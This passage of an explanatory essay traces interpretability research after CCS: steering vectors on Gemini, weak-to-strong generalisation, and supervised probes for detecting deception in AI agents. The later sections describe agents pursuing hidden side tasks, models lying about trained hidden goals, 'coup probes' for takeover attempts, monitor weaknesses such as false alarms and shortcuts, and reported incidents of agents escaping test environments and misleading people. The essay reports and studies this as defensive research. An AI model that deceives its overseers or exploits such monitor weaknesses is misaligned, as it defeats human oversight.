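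This is the clearest documented case of a negative result about CCS changing researchers' plans, though the result was mostly their own. They credit Roger, Emmons and Levinstein with noting earlier that CCS had unimpressive accuracy, but say they changed their minds because of their own attempts to make the method work.

### Steering vectors for Gemini

In 2025, Turner, who had worked on both activation addition and CAA, and Kurzeja reported the end of the other DeepMind project. They had hoped that steering would make Gemini more truthful and provide benefits beyond ordinary safety training. CAA had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that this success did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. They therefore switched to BiDPO, which trains the steering vector instead of averaging activations. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the correct answer more likely and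 a wrong answer less likely, while subtracting it does the reverse.

They trained the vector on 256 TruthfulQA questions. For comparison, they finetuned the model with LoRA on the same questions, and also tried putting all 256 into the prompt as worked examples. These are the percentages of correct multiple-choice answers on two successive versions of Gemini 1.5:

| Method | First version | Second version |
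|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 75 | 75 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 79 | 95 |
| Trained steering vector | about 91 | 93 |
| LoRA finetuning | about 92 | at least 95 |

The vector's gain was 16 points on the first version of the model and nearly 18 on the second. The gain from the baseline, which put examples in the prompt, rose from 4 points to 20 because the newer model learned far more from them. An internal client who had strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt now strongly preferred the system prompt, and the project then ended.

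Turner and Kurzeja also looked for their own mistakes. They concluded that the first version of Gemini 1.5 had been unusually poor at learning from examples, so the vector had beaten a weak baseline, and that noticing this earlier could have saved them a lot of time. An apparent improvement on a separate hallucination test came from a labelling error that marked the wrong answer to every question as correct. They also decided that the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA was a low-quality dataset, which means the gains may never have been gains in truthfulness.

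Turner called the result "largely negative" and credited Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, whose sceptical predictions had been more accurate. In a comment, Turner described noticing an urge to explain the bad results away, and realising that the painful part was having lost a bet. Both researchers remained excited about applying a trained vector only to certain inputs, and Turner still thought that steering had targeted uses.

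This account is unusually good evidence about causes because the same team measured steering and prompting before and after the model changed. It shows that the project ended because of a better model. The team knew about some of the published problems, and cited the loss of general ability that Stickland and colleagues had found as something to watch for, but started the project anyway.

### A change of mood

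Some people reported a change of attitude, which is weaker evidence than a change of plans. The reader who said Emmons's post had dispelled the "mystique" of the CCS loss was writing in LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2023, which opened on 4 December 2024 and ran for about eight weeks. In the announcement, *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, Raemon (2024) encouraged reviewers to say how a post had affected their thinking and their actions. The reader described only an effect on their thinking, including a more nuanced view of whether models represent human concepts as simple directions.

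The reader thought CCS and the early steering experiments came from the same idea about simple representations, and that the "lazy version" of this idea had been more common in general discussion than among the people who worked on the methods. They suggested that a specially designed loss, as in the original approach, might matter more for concepts that lack truth's consistency, since PCA already selects for much of what the CCS loss does.

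By contrast, the critic who wrote the August 2023 essay against interpretability said in the same round of reviews that they had become more optimistic about the field. Their main reason was sparse autoencoders, and another was representation engineering, the approach of Zou and colleagues. The disappointment with CCS was therefore not part of a general loss of interest in models' internals.

### Burns and weak-to-strong generalisation

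By December 2023, when DeepMind's team published its refutation, Burns had moved to a different approach at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a small model supervises a much larger one. The small model stands in for people, who will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The experiment has three steps. The researchers first finetune a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then finetune a large model on these flawed labels. Finally, they finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels, which shows how well it could do. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the weak labels achieved:

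$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{large model with weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels scores 80%, the share is 10/20, or half. A large model that copied its supervisor, including its mistakes, would score zero on this measure.

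The team used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss term that encouraged the large model to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and no method worked consistently in every setting. The team described its methods as proofs of concept, not as something to deploy.

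Burns was pursuing his earlier goal with a new method. He and his colleagues at OpenAI argued that the weak supervisor only has to elicit what the large model already knows, not teach it anything. They described their set-up as a general way to study problems like eliciting latent knowledge, and cited CCS among earlier work on the problem without criticising it. The confidence term also resembles one of the two terms in the CCS loss. Canavan and colleagues pointed out that such terms are similar to unsupervised methods, and noted that their own stress tests did not include weak-to-strong methods.

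The important difference from CCS is that this experiment uses labels. The theorems show that the CCS loss can be as low for a probe that detects "banana" as for one that detects truth. Labels that are right more often than chance favour truth, because a model that followed the added word would disagree with too many of them. But if the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that the large model can represent, the model can learn that pattern too. The OpenAI team acknowledged that this may be a bigger problem in future. Very capable models will probably have prominent representations of human behaviour, whereas GPT-4 may have no particular feature for the mistakes of a small language model. The experiment may therefore make the human simulator problem, in which a model imitates its supervisor, look easier to avoid than it will be.

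This doesn't show that the critiques of CCS caused the move. A large experimental paper published in December 2023 must have been mostly finished before DeepMind's refutation appeared. Burns had known about Roger's results since March, so they could have contributed. His new job at OpenAI is at least as plausible a cause, since it gave him colleagues with similar interests and access to a series of models that few outsiders could finetune.

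Other researchers took up the approach, and it soon had its own theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a strong model outperforms its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree:

$$\text{error}_{\text{strong}} \le \text{error}_{\text{weak}} - \text{disagreement}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement between teacher and student is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no disagreement with it, and so no guaranteed improvement. The paper therefore recommends against training the strong model for too long on weak labels.

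### Supervised probes for deception

After CCS, most of the prominent work on probes moved to probes trained with labels, and the goal shifted from finding out what a model knows to detecting lies and other dangerous acts. Redwood Research had proposed "coup probes" in 2023, supervised probes that would monitor a model's activations for signs of an attempt to seize control. In the winter of 2024–25, one of its researchers still considered them the standard example of a safety technique that uses a model's internals, but regretted that there had been too little experimental follow-up.

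Researchers kept working on probes in 2025 and 2026, in large part because probes need little computation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained in 2025 to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as those in which a user wants investment advice. Their best probes rivalled language models finetuned as monitors while using up to a million times less computation. These probes detect high-stakes situations rather than deception, but the same saving would apply to any probe that reads activations the model has already computed.

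In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues published *Telling FIBS*, which built a training set for deception probes from 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. They dealt with the labelling problem that had attracted DeepMind's team to CCS by using only falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. For example, if a tool returns an error and the assistant then says that it succeeded, anyone can label the statement false without a theory of what the model believes.

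The probes work on transcripts of AI agents that use software tools. After each action, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and run the model on two prepared answers, "Yes" and "No". The score is the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. If the probe gives a falsehood score of 0.9 to "No" and 0.2 to "Yes", the difference is 0.7, which suggests that the agent did something it shouldn't have. Anything in the transcript that raises both outputs equally cancels out. The two answers form a contrast pair much like those in CCS, which Hollinsworth and colleagues name as an early example of a detector that reads activations. The probes keep this part of Burns's method, which Emmons thought was responsible for its accuracy, but not the unsupervised loss.

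They tested the probes on agents that sometimes had a hidden side task, and compared them with language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The figures are AUROC scores in percent:

| Test | Best probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| BashArena | 98.0 | 97.6 |

The margins are small, and some commercial monitors are missing from the SHADE-Arena comparison because they refused too many of the requests. The probes' main advantage is that they take far less compute to run. Another result bears more directly on latent knowledge. The researchers compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One had been trained to have it, so its denial was a lie, while the other's denial was true. Nothing in the text showed which denial was the lie. With a threshold chosen in advance, a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged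 3% of the honest denials. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in a similar test.

A monitor that reads only the text could not have done this. The result still doesn't show that the probe detects what a model believes, because the probe might respond to some other trace of the model's training on the goal. The researchers also acknowledge that nearly all of the training data comes from artificial settings and that only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any written reasoning.

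High AUROC scores can also make a monitor look better than it would be in use. The probe for false statements in *AgentDecept* (2026) scored 0.979. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts containing falsehoods, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. In a batch of 10,000 neutral turns and 100 transcripts containing falsehoods, the first setting would give 200 false alarms and catch about 57 of the transcripts, while the second would give 100 false alarms and catch about 19. Most activity by a deployed agent is presumably honest, so a developer would have to review many false alarms or miss most of the lies.

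Probes trained with labels can also learn the wrong feature. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (von Klinski et al., 2026) reports that probes trained only on neutral contrast data learn shortcuts and fail when the text changes in trivial ways. Some of its probes detected that the prompt called for deception, whether or not the model went on to deceive. Rewriting the training examples in four additional styles was enough for probes to work on styles they had not seen. CCS, which uses no labels, has no equally simple fix. With labels, a probe trained on varied examples can learn which differences to ignore, but an unsupervised method may instead pick up style if that has become the most prominent feature.

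Models may not have a single feature for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different kinds of deception. In 8 of 16 cases, the probe trained for a given kind was among the best three at detecting it. But many of the probes detected some kinds, such as hoaxes and forgery, quite well, which suggests that the probes also share a more general signal. As of late 2026, supervised probes use little enough compute and are accurate enough to be a serious option for monitoring AI agents, but they are not reliable enough to be used alone.

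### How the two lines of research fared

Research on label-free truth probing shrank after 2023, though researchers still published repairs to CCS and explanations of it. In the best-known later attempt to elicit knowledge without labels, Wen and colleagues used no probe and finetuned models on labels the models had generated themselves. Steering research expanded. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared 19 steering methods, along with prompting and finetuning, and eight of the 19 came from papers dated 2026. Some of these methods rotate the activations instead of adding a vector to them, and others train a separate network that produces a new intervention for each request.

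As steering research grew, researchers developed new methods to improve on results that had counted against steering in 2024. Yang and colleagues, for example, cite findings by Tan, Braun, Stickland and their colleagues as reasons to measure side effects, transfer to other languages, and dependence on the training examples.

Researchers also kept looking for steering methods that need no labels. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) trains an intervention from two contrasting words placed in template sentences, with no labels saying which answers people prefer. With 800 such pairs, it beat prompting by a factor of 6.9 on a combined steering score for moral dilemmas, and did better on five of the six values tested. The comparison may be less favourable on a larger model, because this one had only about a billion parameters and small models tend to follow prompts less well. Still, it is much easier to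 check whether steering has changed a model's answers as intended than whether a probe has found what a model knows.

Ease of use probably helps explain why so many people tried both steering vectors and CCS in 2023, but not why they continued only with steering. A steering vector takes little computation and leaves the model's weights alone. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* presents this as an advantage over defences built into training, which have to anticipate a threat before deployment. CCS was about as easy to use, since it also left the weights alone and its code was public, and PCA on the same contrast pairs was simpler still. Steering research has also kept growing as many of its methods have become more complicated.

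A fuller explanation is that partial success is more useful in steering than in label-free truth probing. Someone who steers a model can read the results and discard a vector that doesn't work. Steering strength is also adjustable, so a method can be useful even if it does worse than prompting on average. A label-free truth probe is meant for questions that nobody can check. If it is only partly accurate, it is of little use, because nobody can tell which answers are wrong. Canavan and colleagues warn that if people used an unsupervised method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways humans wouldn't notice, they might learn that it didn't work only after a catastrophe.

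If this explanation is right, label-free methods should have remained in use mainly where people can check the results, and they have. Wen and colleagues tested theirs on benchmarks with known answers and used it to train a chat assistant, whose replies people can judge. The explanation also fits the growth of supervised probes. A probe that catches half of the lies can use little compute to select transcripts for a monitor that needs more.

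Who published the critiques may also have affected how many people heard about them, but it doesn't seem to have determined whether researchers left the field. The refutation of CCS came from a leading AI company, and LessWrong's editors featured the discussion of it, while the main critique of CAA came from a less prominent group. But the company that refuted CCS also published the negative result on Gemini, with one of the inventors of steering as an author, and research on steering continued to grow.

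The critics' recommendations seem to have made more difference. DeepMind's team told readers not to expect much from CCS, while most critics of steering wanted to improve it. Wu's group, for example, followed the trained method in its AxBench paper with another, RePS, later in 2025. The critiques also differed in what they attacked. People had expected CCS to find truth because of an argument about consistency, which the theorems invalidated. The case for steering had always been that it visibly changed behaviour, so evidence that it sometimes failed gave researchers a problem to solve. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

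### What was already changing

Several of the later lines of work had started before the critique that might seem to have caused them:

| Line of work | Early sign | Critique that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised truth classifiers | Azaria and Mitchell, by June 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues, December 2023 |
| Sparse autoencoders at Anthropic | May 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues, December 2023 |
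| Weak-to-strong generalisation | paper in December 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues, the same month |
| Trained steering vectors | BiDPO, around June 2024 | Tan and colleagues, July 2024 |

Sparse autoencoders are the strongest rival explanation for the decline of CCS, because they competed for the same researchers. In May 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team described its plans for dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, in a post on Transformer Circuits Thread. The team wanted to deal with superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Early experiments had persuaded the team that there would be no very easy solution, so it was building the infrastructure for a large, systematic investigation. Roger's post had appeared two months earlier, but the team's stated reasons had nothing to do with CCS.

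Sparse autoencoders also suited people who had liked CCS for needing no labels. They extract many directions at once, which researchers interpret later, so they don't depend on truth being the most prominent direction. Some interest in unsupervised methods probably moved to sparse autoencoders and would have done so even if CCS had worked somewhat better.

Better models affected the two fields differently. They made prompting a harder baseline to beat, which ended the Gemini project. They also made labelled data much easier to produce. Hollinsworth and colleagues used language models to write some of their follow-up questions and answers and to filter the labels. Using Claude Fable 5 as the judge, they estimated that only 0.74% of the labels were wrong. In 2022, unsupervised methods were attractive partly because they saved people the trouble of labelling, but that advantage has largely gone.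 People still can't supply labels for questions beyond their own knowledge, so the deeper reason for avoiding labels remains.

Demand for monitoring also grew. Hollinsworth and colleagues motivate their work with recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. After such incidents, developers would have wanted deception detectors that need little compute, regardless of how CCS had fared.

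There is little evidence about funding, because none of the researchers who described changing course mentioned it, though people seldom do in such accounts. Money for label-free methods was still available in 2026, since Canavan and colleagues did their study as part of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and a fellowship at Anthropic. One of their coauthors was Roger, who had published the first experiments against CCS three years earlier.
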